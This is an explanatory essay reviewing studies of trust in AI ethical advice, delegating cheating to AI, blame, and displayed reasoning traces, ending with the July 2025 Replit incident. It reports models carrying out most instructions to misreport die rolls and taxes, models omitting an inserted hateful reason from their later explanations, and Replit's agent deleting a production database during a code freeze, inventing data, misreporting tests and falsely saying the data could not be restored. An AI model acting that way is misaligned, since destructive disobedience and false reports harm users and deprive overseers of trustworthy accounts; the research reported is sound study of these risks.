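*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) uses 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' letters. GPT-4 answered the same letters, using one of Appiah's replies as a model of style. In a pilot study, people who didn't know which answer was which chose GPT-4's as more useful 57% of the time. The 11 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics who compared the answers chose GPT-4's 55.5% of the time, but with so few experts, that preference could be due to chance.

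The main experiment had 642 participants in three groups. The first group saw only the dilemmas and said whether they would rather have advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI 27.4% of the time. The second group read both pieces of advice, labelled with their sources, and preferred the AI's 46.8% of the time. The third group read the same advice without labels and preferred the AI's 53.7% of the time.

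The experiment doesn't establish that reading the AI's reasons overcame people's aversion to it. The first group said whom they would like to hear from, while the other two said which advice was more useful to the letter writer. As the researchers acknowledge, the change of question may account for some of the jump from 27.4% to 46.8%. They also didn't vary whether the advice came with reasons. Only the comparison between the second and third groups isolates the effect of the AI label, which reduced preference for the AI's advice by about seven percentage points.

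In four dilemmas, contrary to the overall trend, people were less favourable to the AI after reading its advice. The researchers noticed that these were less emotional cases, such as whether to move someone's unattended beach gear. In all four, Appiah had said clearly what to do, while GPT-4 had been more abstract. This observation was made after the fact and from very few cases, but it fits the idea that people who ask for moral advice want a verdict more than a discussion.

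Appiah's own explanation, as Terwiesch recounts it in Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* (2026), is that the AI is persuasive and has found a "cultural average" through its broad training. Advice close to average opinion would please most readers in a blind comparison, but it could still be poor advice for someone with an unusual problem, and no preference rating would reveal this.

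In a third study, *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), 153 participants read yes-or-no judgments on a range of scenarios, each with a short justification written by a person or by one of two GPT-3.5 models. They said whether they agreed and guessed the source, earning a small bonus for each correct guess. They guessed correctly 64% of the time with the older model and 71% with the newer one.

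In scenarios with no moral stakes, participants agreed more with the justifications that people had written. In the hardest moral scenarios, which included the footbridge dilemma, they agreed more with the AI's. But they agreed less with justifications they *believed* an AI had written. Many must have agreed with an AI's justification while believing a human had written it.

The researchers call this an anti-AI bias. However, participants guessed the source themselves instead of being randomly assigned a label. Some may have guessed that a person wrote a justification because they liked it, which would produce the same pattern with the cause reversed. The Wharton experiment avoided this problem by controlling the labels, so its seven points are the better estimate of the effect of knowing the source.

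Style complicates all such comparisons. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni and Fernandes, 2024), people who didn't know the source rated GPT-4's moral reasoning above humans' on almost every dimension, including trustworthiness. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes this to wording and points out that undergraduates wrote the human answers. When Garcia and colleagues had an AI shorten the older model's justifications and add typing errors, participants found them harder to identify as AI-written, and the preference for the AI's answers in the hardest scenarios disappeared.

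### Letting a machine do the cheating

In the studies so far, people formed an opinion or decided how to divide a possible prize, but people can also delegate the act itself to an AI. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, using a simple test of honesty. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported each one. They earned the reported number in cents, so they could make more money by lying.

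Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others used one of three methods to instruct a simple program to report for them. The table gives the approximate share who reported honestly throughout or instructed the program to do so.

| Who reported, and how | What the participant had to do | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Report each roll | 95% |
| A program following rules | Specify the number to report for each possible roll | 75% |
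| A program trained on examples | Choose one of three sets of example reports: accurate, sometimes inflated, or always six | 50% |
| A program given a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

The first study had 597 participants, all of whom had to use their assigned method. In a second study, with 801 participants, those offered a program could choose whether to use it. About half used it, and their honesty rates were nearly the same as in the first study.

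The researchers explain the pattern by how plainly each method makes people state the lie. Writing the rule "if the die shows two, report six" puts the fraud into words. Someone who turns a dial towards profit asks for the same thing without saying how the program should do it, so they can tell themselves that they only set a goal and the program chose the method. The only way to earn more from a die roll is to misreport it, but people can set the dial without thinking that through. This plausible deniability can ease a person's own conscience as well as help them answer an accuser.

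Two details suggest that deniability doesn't fully explain the results. First, honesty fell by about 20 points even when people had to write the rules themselves, which the researchers had not expected. Handing over the task seems to loosen people's standards somewhat even when they have to state the lie explicitly. Second, only the setting at the accuracy end of the seven-setting dial counted as honest, so a participant who didn't quite understand the dial and left it near the middle would have counted as a partial cheat. The main results still held, though, when the researchers measured how much people misreported instead of sorting them into categories. They also asked participants about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern, so the psychological explanation remains an inference from the behaviour.

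Most people now instruct AI in ordinary language, which can be explicit or vague. In a third study, 390 participants wrote instructions for both a human and an AI agent. They described about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating, and they did not ask AI agents to cheat significantly more often than human agents. In a tax-reporting task, people wanted AI agents to declare an average of 82.9% of their income, slightly less than the 85.0% they wanted human agents to declare.

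Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money, whereas the language models carried out about 95% in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all since superseded, and current ones may refuse more often. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instructions. General reminders about honesty were less effective.

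When someone refuses an instruction, the person who gave it learns that someone else sees it as wrong. Delegating to a compliant program removes that check, and also spares people from telling the lie themselves. Still, after trying both delegating the task and doing it themselves, 74% said they would rather do it themselves in future, including a majority of those who had cheated.

### Who gets the blame

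After a task delegated to an AI system goes wrong, an explanation from the system might change whom people hold responsible. Many advocates of explainable AI hope it will help trace responsibility back to the people who built or used the system.

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* that explanations given after a decision could lead people to blame the system and draw attention away from its developers. They reason that blame is partly a response to the reasons someone acted on, so a system that offers reasons can look like something that acts on reasons and can be blamed. The paper's argument is conceptual, and it reports no experiment of its own.

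The argument also applies to the people the decision affects. Suppose a loan applicant reads in the explanation from a bank's system that it would have approved her loan if she had offered more collateral. The explanation makes the outcome seem within her control, even if she has nothing more to offer. Others may then hold her partly responsible for the refusal. Since developers decide what the explanations contain, they could exploit both effects.

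Three of the researchers, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, later tested part of this in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), which reports three studies with 1,153 participants in total. The first study found that whether the system gave a simple explanation for a harmful decision had no effect on how much people blamed the system, its developers or its users. This is evidence that merely giving reasons neither makes a system a scapegoat nor makes people hold humans to account.

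When the system gave a clearly discriminatory reason, such as a person's race or gender, participants blamed its developers and users more, but did not blame the system itself more. How much they blamed the system depended mostly on whether they thought blaming a machine made sense.

The researchers also cite an earlier experiment in which people blamed users less when a machine explained why it had made a mistake. That seems to conflict with their own result, but both findings could be right because the explanations differed. An explanation of a mistake may attribute the fault to the machine, while an explanation of a decision need not mention any fault.

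Other work also suggests that people shift blame more easily between humans than between humans and machines. In the experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), adding a developer to the story lowered participants' ratings of the human user but left their judgments of the AI largely unchanged. Those experiments didn't vary explanations. Blame also doesn't determine who should pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites earlier research in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more.

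### Reasons before the act

The evidence that reasons fail to change what people do comes from advice about one hypothetical dilemma, where giving reasons made a verdict look better but didn't lead more people to follow it. In the blame experiments, participants judged other people's decisions, and their judgments depended on whether the reason revealed something damning. None of these experiments tested whether an explanation changes what people ask a machine to do for them.

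The die-roll results suggest where an explanation might make a difference. Suppose someone set the dial to "maximize profit" and the program replied, "I will report a six every time, whatever the die shows." The user would then have to approve an explicit lie, much as people did when they wrote the rules themselves. Honesty was about 60 points higher with rules than with the dial, though reading a lie and clicking "OK" may feel less wrong than writing one.

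Such a statement would have to come before the act and describe the plan accurately. A program that described the same plan as "optimising your reported results" would still give the user deniability. The same could happen when people ask chatbots about personal decisions, if the reply presents what they already wanted to do as the considerate choice.

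## Displayed reasoning: what it does to users' judgment of answers

Showing people a model's reasoning tends to make them trust the model more and accept more of its right answers. The evidence that it also makes them accept more wrong answers is weaker than researchers sometimes suggest. In the experiments, people handled wrong answers best when they had something to check the reasons against, such as a linked source or a figure that contradicted the conclusion.

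### How a model writes a reasoning trace

A language model generates text one word or part of a word at a time, and each piece depends on all the text before it. A reasoning model generates its trace before its answer, so the trace can affect the answer. Developers use traces because models solve hard problems better when they work through intermediate steps. Traces were not originally meant to explain answers to users.

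Palod and colleagues print a typical trace, in which DeepSeek R1, an open model whose traces anyone can read, solves an integral from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The trace starts with a shortcut for integrals of this form and a doubt about whether it is always valid. The model then derives the shortcut again, carries out the integration, compares the result with the four options and picks the first. The last lines are about formatting the answer for a computer program.

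The researchers had a second model summarise this trace. The summary gives the shortcut without deriving it and replaces the integration with the words "After performing the necessary calculations". Someone who knows calculus could find a slip in the full trace, but not in a summary that omits the calculation.

Companies mostly show summaries of a model's reasoning, probably in part because full traces are long, repetitive and hard to read. They may also want to stop competitors from using full traces to train their own models.

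### Whether the trace shows what produced the answer

A reasoning trace can influence a model's answer and still omit other influences on it. In earlier research, models gave biased answers without mentioning the bias in their traces. In 2025, Anthropic researchers slipped hints into questions and found similar omissions, which they reported in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*.

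In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted a reason into the model's reasoning trace, then checked whether the answer followed it and whether the model mentioned it when asked.

The researchers used 50 requests for top-five lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Without interference, each model almost always included one particular item, such as Einstein in the list of scientists. The researchers then inserted a reason for leaving him out at the start of the trace. One hateful reason was that the model must avoid Einstein because he is human and it hates humans. A milder one was that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. The model continued the trace from there and wrote its list, and the researchers then asked why it had not mentioned Einstein.

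| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists with the expected item, nothing inserted | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Lists with the expected item, hateful reason inserted | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Lists with the expected item, mild reason inserted | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Later explanations that gave the hateful reason | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Later explanations that gave the mild reason | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |

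The inserted text plainly changed the lists, so the traces did affect the models' answers. But averaged over the three models, 92% of the explanations they gave afterwards left out the hateful reason. Many gave a respectable reason instead, such as wanting to cover a diversity of fields.

The models could evidently refer back to the trace at least some of the time, since one reply described a "highly unprofessional, emotionally charged instruction" in the private thinking section. They also gave the mild reason far more often than the hateful one, which suggests that a reason is more likely to get into the explanation if it is presentable. One would expect this of models trained not to write hateful things. Hao and colleagues go further and speak of concealment. They found that patterns of internal activity related to deception and sycophancy were strong while the models wrote these explanations.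 That is suggestive, but it doesn't establish that the models had anything like an intention to deceive.

The percentages for mild reasons may also be too low. The researchers describe asking the follow-up question after all 30,000 lists written with an inserted reason, which would include lists that named Einstein. In those cases, an honest reply could not explain why he was left out, because he wasn't. If every explanation that gave the inserted reason came after a real omission, DeepSeek-R1's rate among lists that omitted him would be 63% for mild reasons, instead of 35%, but still only 7% for hateful ones.

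The experiment used only three open models and an artificial influence, and the influences on an ordinary answer are probably harder to put into a sentence. Still, the results give some support to showing people the trace. Anyone who read it would have seen the line about hating humans, which they would usually have missed if they had only asked for an explanation afterwards. A model-written summary of the trace would help only if it included that line.

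Most users care more about whether an answer is right than about why the model gave it. A trace that helps explain why a model answered as it did may do little to help them judge whether the answer is right.

### Five ways to present the same answers

Palod and colleagues tested the second purpose directly. They recruited high school graduates, who knew enough science to follow an argument about an exam problem but mostly not enough to solve it. Each participant saw eight maths, physics or chemistry problems with DeepSeek R1's answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged to be right or wrong.

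Participants were split into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers. Each of the others also saw either the full trace, a summary of it, a one-sided explanation of why the answer was correct, or a two-sided explanation of why it might or might not be correct. A different model wrote the explanations. For the one-sided version, it was told to explain why the answer was correct, even when the answer was wrong.

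The first two rows of the table come from the paper. The last row applies the formula for discrimination, z(H) − z(F), to them.

| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary | One-sided explanation | Two-sided explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 60.4% | 75.0% | 66.0% | 74.0% | 67.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 54.2% | 54.0% | 51.0% | 58.0% | 46.9% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.54 |

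People accepted 54% of wrong answers with or without a trace, but seeing a trace raised their acceptance of right answers by nearly 15 points. People who saw traces told right answers from wrong ones as well as people who saw two-sided explanations did. These results don't support what the paper's abstract says about traces, which is that they, like one-sided explanations, make people accept more answers whether or not they are correct, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell the difference.

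The results for one-sided explanations fit the abstract better, because acceptance of wrong answers rose by about four percentage points. But each percentage is based on about 100 judgments, so a four-point difference could easily be due to chance.

The paper's more formal analysis doesn't settle the matter, because it compares the other groups only with the two-sided one and never tests traces against no explanation. Two differences relevant to reliance were statistically significant. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.7 times as high with one-sided explanations as with two-sided ones, and people who saw only answers made fewer correct judgments than those who saw two-sided explanations. Traces and two-sided explanations did not differ significantly on right answers, wrong answers or overall accuracy.

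The answer-only group and the two-sided group each accepted 110 of 192 answers, but the two-sided group accepted seven more right answers and seven fewer wrong ones. The entire improvement rests on that small amount of data. If the improvement is real, it is the right kind, because people chose better without becoming more or less willing to accept answers in general. In the integral example, the reasons against the answer included a sign error that would have led to the second option. An objection like that gives the reader a particular step to check.

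The traces may also have improved participants' judgment because people often found them unhelpful and were then less likely to accept the answer. After each problem, participants said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said it had for 83% of the one-sided explanations but for 56.5% of the traces, even though only the traces had preceded the answer. They accepted the answer 87% of the time when they found a trace helpful and 36% of the time when they didn't.

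The paper's figures also imply that a trace's helpfulness was only weak evidence of whether the answer was right. About 55% of answers with helpful traces were right, against about 44% of those with unhelpful ones. Since half of all answers were right, finding the trace helpful should have moved a reader from even odds to about 1.2 to 1, but readers reacted as if it were far stronger evidence.

The trace and the two-sided explanation helped most on problems that people didn't already know how to solve. When people thought they might solve a problem given more time, they judged 47% of answers correctly with the answer alone, 62% with the trace and 64% with the two-sided explanation. When they said they could not solve it, the figures were 47%, 59% and 57%. On the few problems that people said they knew at once, those who saw only the answer did best, at 80%. Presumably they checked it against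 their own solution and didn't need an argument for it.

### More trust, and no better scores

A much larger experiment found that a summary of the reasoning improved only people's opinion of the AI. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) had 559 people solve ten logical reasoning problems, of the kind used in US law school admissions, with a chat assistant available. The researchers chose the problems so that the AI alone got five of the ten right.

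One group saw only the assistant's answers. A second saw a summary of its reasoning and the answer. The third saw the full reasoning trace and had to press a button to see the answer. The table gives averages.

| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved (of 10) | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
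| How interesting and exciting it was to use (−3 to 3) | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.32 |

People who saw full traces did worse, and the summary made no difference to scores, although the researchers had predicted that any kind of trace would raise them. The people who saw full traces thought they had solved as many problems as everyone else.

The result for full traces is hard to interpret. The other two groups used GPT-5, whose full traces aren't available, so the researchers gave the third group a smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b. The two models scored the same on these ten problems, but one may have written more confusingly or made more tempting mistakes. The button is another difference. Fernandes and colleagues argue that it should have helped by giving people a chance to think before seeing the answer, but some could have moved on without looking at the answer.

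The comparison between summaries and answers alone is cleaner, because GPT-5 produced both. People who saw summaries trusted the AI more and found it much more enjoyable to use, but they solved the same number of problems. A company that only asked customers which version they liked would ship the summaries without learning whether they helped.

Enjoying the AI may have made people overconfident. Those who rated it as more interesting and exciting overestimated their own scores more, and once the researchers accounted for these ratings, trust no longer predicted overestimation. The researchers think people mistook a smooth exchange for a sign that they were doing well. But people rated the AI after finishing the task, so those who thought they had done well may have rated it more highly as a result.

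Participants in this study also described in their own words how they had used the AI, which gives some direct evidence about roles. In the full-trace group, 35% used it as their main source of answers. One participant "just followed exactly what it suggested". Another 31% had it guide them through the problem, and 21% worked out their own answer first and then compared it with the AI's. In the summary group, 28% used the AI as their main source, 39% had it guide them, and 29% compared it with their own answer.

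The people who took the AI's answers treated it much as an oracle, while those who compared its reasoning with their own treated it more like a collaborator. One of the latter wrote that they kept their own answer whenever the AI's reasoning failed to persuade them. People who saw the same display therefore gave the AI quite different roles. Full traces might lead more people to treat the AI as an oracle, as the researchers suggest, but the difference between 35% and 28% could be due to chance. The researchers did not classify the answer-only group in this way, so it is unknown whether showing any reasoning changes the role people give the system.

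Some participants asked the AI to shorten its full trace or "dumb it down", effectively asking for the summary the other group had received.

### When the reader knows something the AI doesn't

On the exam problems, people mostly had less knowledge than the AI. But people often consult an AI when they have information it can't have, such as how a job candidate came across in person. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) studied this situation in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*.

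The study's 752 participants played hiring managers. They had to work out from ten past decisions what kind of candidate the company hired, then predict the outcome for new candidates. For the first 20 candidates, both they and the AI saw ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which mattered more than either of the others. The researchers told them that the AI could not see this rating.

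For each candidate, participants made their own decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then decided again, earning 7.5 cents for each correct decision. Some saw only a message that the AI was thinking. Others watched its reasoning appear word by word, as either one line of argument or three that reached the same conclusion.

When people and the AI had the same information, showing the AI's reasoning barely changed how often people agreed with it. Their final decisions agreed with the AI 88.7% of the time without reasoning, 90.0% with the short version and 90.7% with the long one. When people also had a rating that the AI lacked, they rightly agreed with the AI less often, but agreement fell less among those who saw reasoning (to about 81% or 82%) than among those who didn't (to 77.3%).

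Accuracy followed the same pattern. Learning about personality fit improved people's accuracy by 18.2 points when they saw no reasoning, 16.2 points when they saw the short version and 15.0 points when they saw the long one. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning led people to rely less on what they knew.

"Crowded out" is a strong phrase for a loss of two or three points from a gain of eighteen. The researchers also report that displayed reasoning made people modestly more accurate in the first half, when following the AI was a good idea. People who start higher have less to gain, so part of the difference in gains may come from better decisions early on rather than worse ones later.

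The effect on agreement is more convincing and a little troubling. Seeing the AI's reasoning led a few more participants to agree with it, even though they had already committed to their own decision and stood to lose money by being wrong. They also knew exactly what the AI was missing. Its reasoning could not include anything about personality fit, so it had no bearing on the most important question, however sensible it sounded.

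The long version was no more persuasive than the short one, whereas the longer explanations in the study by Steyvers and colleagues made readers more confident. But in the hiring experiment, even the short version gave a complete argument for the recommendation, and the two extra arguments in the long version used the same two ratings.

### Links and contradictions

Explanations can be more useful when the reader has a way to test them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people yes-or-no questions that most people get wrong, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI called Theta. The researchers had prepared the answers with existing chatbots so they could control whether each one was right, whether it included an explanation, and whether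 it included three clickable sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations.

The percentages are from the paper, and the last row again follows from them.

| | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Explanation and sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Discrimination (d′) | −0.33 | −0.17 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

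Discrimination is negative in the first column because people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions where the wrong answer sounds plausible.

Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. This is clearer evidence than Palod and colleagues have for the same claim, because it comes from many more judgments. Sources improved people's judgment, raising acceptance of right answers and lowering acceptance of wrong ones. When answers came with both explanations and sources, people accepted the most right answers, but also many more wrong ones than with sources alone.

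The sources were real and mostly accurate, even when Theta's answer was wrong, so a reader who followed a link could discover the mistake. But 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta's answer was wrong, people who clicked got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links and ignored them. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful and done better anyway. Irrelevant or invented links would not give users the same help.

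Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. For example, Theta wrongly answered yes to the question about Brazil, but its explanation gave the country's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, making Brazil's share about half, not two thirds. People accepted wrong answers with contradictory explanations 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations.

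The contradictions arose by accident and affected only three questions, so some of that difference may come from the questions themselves. Still, about seven in ten people accepted an answer even though its own figures showed it was wrong. Kim and colleagues thought most people would be able to spot these contradictions because the explanations were short and needed no special knowledge.

### Which flaws people notice

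Readers notice errors in an explanation more readily than omissions. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a picture and a short description of a social situation, along with an AI's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed an important step, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail. Participants reported whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

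| | Said there was an error | Agreement with verdict (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Most people spotted contradictions and invented details, and trusted the system less as a result, but most didn't notice when steps were missing. The researchers also found that missing steps were the most common flaw in reasoning that models produced without tampering. Participants were asked directly about errors, so someone reading a chatbot's reply at home would probably notice fewer.

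People who agreed with the verdict tended to trust the system and to report fewer errors. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that people judge the reasoning by whether they like the conclusion. Some surely do, but others may have noticed an invented detail and reasonably doubted the verdict because of it. The averages in the table suggest that this happened, because the researchers decided who saw which flaw. The experiment supports a narrower claim about carelessness, that people detected fewer errors when a confident tone replaced a neutral one, while their trust stayed about the same.

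People also sometimes judge a correct answer more harshly when the reasoning shown with it is flawed. In *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026), 68 participants saw answers to factual questions with either sound or flawed reasoning. In the paper's example, the correct answer is that Miami is not on the American West Coast. The flawed reasoning starts by placing Miami in California but still reaches that answer.

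Participants accepted 94% of the answers with sound reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning. They also trusted the information and the system less when the reasoning was flawed. If the other questions resembled the example, the people who rejected an answer because of its reasoning were rejecting a correct one. That would be underreliance on the answer, though it may be sensible caution about a system whose reasoning placed Miami in California.

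The questions were easy enough that many participants must have known the answers, which limits how much the reasoning could have influenced them. A sentence saying that the AI was confident or unsure also affected whether people accepted its answers, much as confidence wording did in the study by Steyvers and colleagues. It made no significant difference whether the reasoning appeared at once, after a delay or only when people clicked a button. But each of those groups had only about 23 people, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

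Participants in the study by Sun and colleagues said in their comments that they read the reasoning to check the answer. Several wanted numbered steps so they could see where the reasoning went wrong. This is how a person uses a tool or questions a colleague. The comments are encouraging, but people also describe themselves as more careful than they are. Fernandes and colleagues found that the participants who reported the most planning and monitoring of their own thinking overestimated their scores the most.

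### When a reason is evidence

ChatGPT's assurance that *Varghese* was a real case was no evidence that it was, because ChatGPT gave the same assurance about cases it had invented. Likewise, the reasons an AI system displays are evidence for its answer only to the extent that it gives worse reasons for wrong answers, and they help readers only if readers can tell the better reasons from the worse.

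The one-sided explanations in the exam experiment nearly failed the first part of the test by design. The model had to argue that every answer was correct, so the quality of its argument depended largely on its skill at arguing. A full trace has a somewhat better chance of passing, because a model heading for a wrong answer may double back, get confused or make a visible slip. The faint signal in the unhelpful traces may have come from this. A summary can remove that signal by turning a muddled trace into a tidy paragraph.

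The second part of the test is about effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduce overreliance when they make an answer easier to check. For example, highlighting the relevant sentence in a long contract lets the reader confirm the answer without reading the rest. This is the best argument for displaying reasons, and it's compatible with the disappointing results above, because a trace several times longer than the problem it solves may take more effort to check than it saves.

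Fernandes and colleagues interpret that research differently, as predicting that people will rely less on an AI when its explanation takes more effort. They treat their own result for full traces as evidence against that prediction. But if the benefit of an explanation depends on how easy it is to check, we would expect little benefit from a long trace. Their study did not fairly test either interpretation, because they did not measure how much work it took to find a mistake in a trace or a summary.

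Most people in the study by Kim and colleagues accepted the answer, even though they could have checked it in a few seconds by comparing 213 million with two thirds of 430 million. Making answers easy to check is therefore not enough. A program could do some of the checking by flagging figures that contradict the conclusion. Kim and colleagues suggest highlighting such inconsistencies and moving the sources above the explanation, where people are more likely to use them.

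Fernandes and colleagues propose that the system ask people for their own reasoning before showing them the AI's. This is reasonable, since the people who compared the AI's reasoning with their own were at least able to disagree with it. But the hiring experiment suggests that it won't be enough. Participants in that experiment always decided first, and the AI's reasoning still drew some of them away from what they knew. However, they only had to choose yes or no, and someone who has written down why a candidate seems right may be harder to sway.

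Two-sided explanations are easy to get, because a user can ask any chatbot for the best case against its answer. The evidence for them is thin, with seven judgments on each side in one small experiment, and a model can produce weak objections as easily as weak support. But two-sided explanations address omission, the flaw that readers are worst at noticing. An agent that argues for an option it prefers could mislead someone with reasons that are all true by leaving out the reasons against it. Checking each reason would not reveal the omission, but asking for the other side might.

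## Replit's coding agent and its account of a deleted database

In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's database. When the customer asked about it, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and wrongly said that the data could not be restored. No published evidence shows whether "panicked" describes anything that happened inside the agent.

### What happened in July 2025

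Jason Lemkin is an investor and the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. He was using Replit's agent to build a directory of business executives and try out "vibe coding", in which someone describes an app in ordinary language and an AI agent writes it. The agent could also run commands on the app's database.

The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that the user loved Replit at first. After spending $607.70 on top of his subscription in three and a half days, he called it the most addictive app he had used since childhood. But he also complained that the agent invented data, misreported test results and ignored his orders not to change the code without permission.

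On 18 July, Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted his live production database during a code freeze, along with screenshots of the conversation that followed. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, he asked the agent to confirm that it had wiped the whole database without his permission during the freeze. The agent confirmed this and listed what it had done. It wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", and when Lemkin asked it to rate the severity of its actions out of 100, it gave 95.

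The agent also told Lemkin that rolling the project back to an earlier saved state was impossible because it had "destroyed all database versions". On 19 July, he reported that the rollback had worked. The next day Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, called it unacceptable and announced changes to the product. NDTV reported that he also promised a refund and a postmortem.

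Much of the story rests on Lemkin's posts or on text that the agent generated.

| Claim | Who made it | Support from Replit |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted data from the production database | Lemkin, the agent | Masad confirmed it |
| Lemkin had ordered a freeze | Lemkin, the agent | Masad acknowledged complaints about freezes in general |
| Lemkin had warned the agent eleven times in capitals | Lemkin | None published |
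| The agent invented people and misreported tests | Lemkin | None published |
| The database held 1,206 executives and over 1,196 companies | The agent, then Lemkin's company | None published |
| The agent "panicked" after database queries came back empty | The agent | None published |
| The data could not be restored | The agent | Replit called this a hallucination |
| The rollback worked | Lemkin | Replit confirmed that the data was restored |

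The two entries about restoring the data draw on SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025). The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that Lemkin never published his full prompts or the whole sequence of events. The Stack also considered "production" a grand word for what it saw as a hastily built pet project.

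Later summaries introduced new errors. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), wrongly lists permanent data loss. Communications of the ACM's *Would AI Lie to You?* reports that the agent denied the deletion, but the screenshots show it agreeing that it had deleted the database.

The agent's account contains at least one doubtful detail besides the rollback. It wrote that it had destroyed "months of work", but Lemkin had been building the app for about nine days. Some of the contact data may have been older, so the phrase could be partly right. Someone apologising for a disaster might also use that phrase whatever the project's age.

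### Orders, reproaches and a short rejection

Lemkin's instructions to freeze the code treated the agent as a tool. Yet in the post announcing the deletion, which LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* reproduces, he wrote that "we rewrote core pages" earlier that day, as he might have written about working with a colleague. Afterwards he reproached it like a colleague and asked it to explain itself and grade its conduct. It had already written an apology email at his request the day before.

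He also treated the agent as an oracle on one point, since he seems to have believed it when it wrote that the data was gone. He told Fortune that he would have challenged the claim had he known then what he knew now.

These roles overlapped more than they followed one another. In the middle of his reproaches, Lemkin wrote that he understood Replit was "a tool, with flaws like every tool", then asked how anyone could use it if it "ignores all orders". The same complaint could describe a broken tool that doesn't respond to its controls or a colleague who ignores instructions.

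On 18 July he wrote that he would never trust Replit again, but he was back at work on it the next day. On 20 July the agent broke another freeze. He said this happened within seconds of his posting that freezes could not be enforced, and he concluded that the service wasn't ready for its intended users. Two days later he wrote that AI agents "cannot be trusted", but that he would keep using the app, partly because he already knew it.

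### What Lemkin did afterwards

In SaaStr's *The brutal truth about "vibe coding" your way to production*, Lemkin described shipping three simpler apps in 30 days, though the executive directory still hadn't launched. He admitted he had trusted the first agent blindly and kept no backups of his own. He now called agents capable junior developers who hallucinate with confidence, "not infallible oracles", and warned readers not to believe an agent's report that it had tested something.

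He had also changed how he worked. For a calculator that estimates what a start-up is worth, he did the statistical analysis outside Replit and gave its agent only finished tables to display. He kept SaaStr's main archive of articles on a separate system that the agent could not touch. Even so, a rounding error that skewed some valuations by 37% went unnoticed for three weeks.

By late 2025 Lemkin's tone had changed again. "The Replit AI agent isn't a tool anymore", he wrote in SaaStr's *The Day AI Agents Stopped Being Tools and Became My Team* (2025), crediting its ability to remember his apps and preferences. In 2026 he appeared on stage with Masad and showed a marketing agent, built on Replit and named 10K, that gave him and a colleague three tasks each day. SaaStr quotes neither of them complaining about this, and Lemkin wrote, "We already report to 10K in every practical sense".

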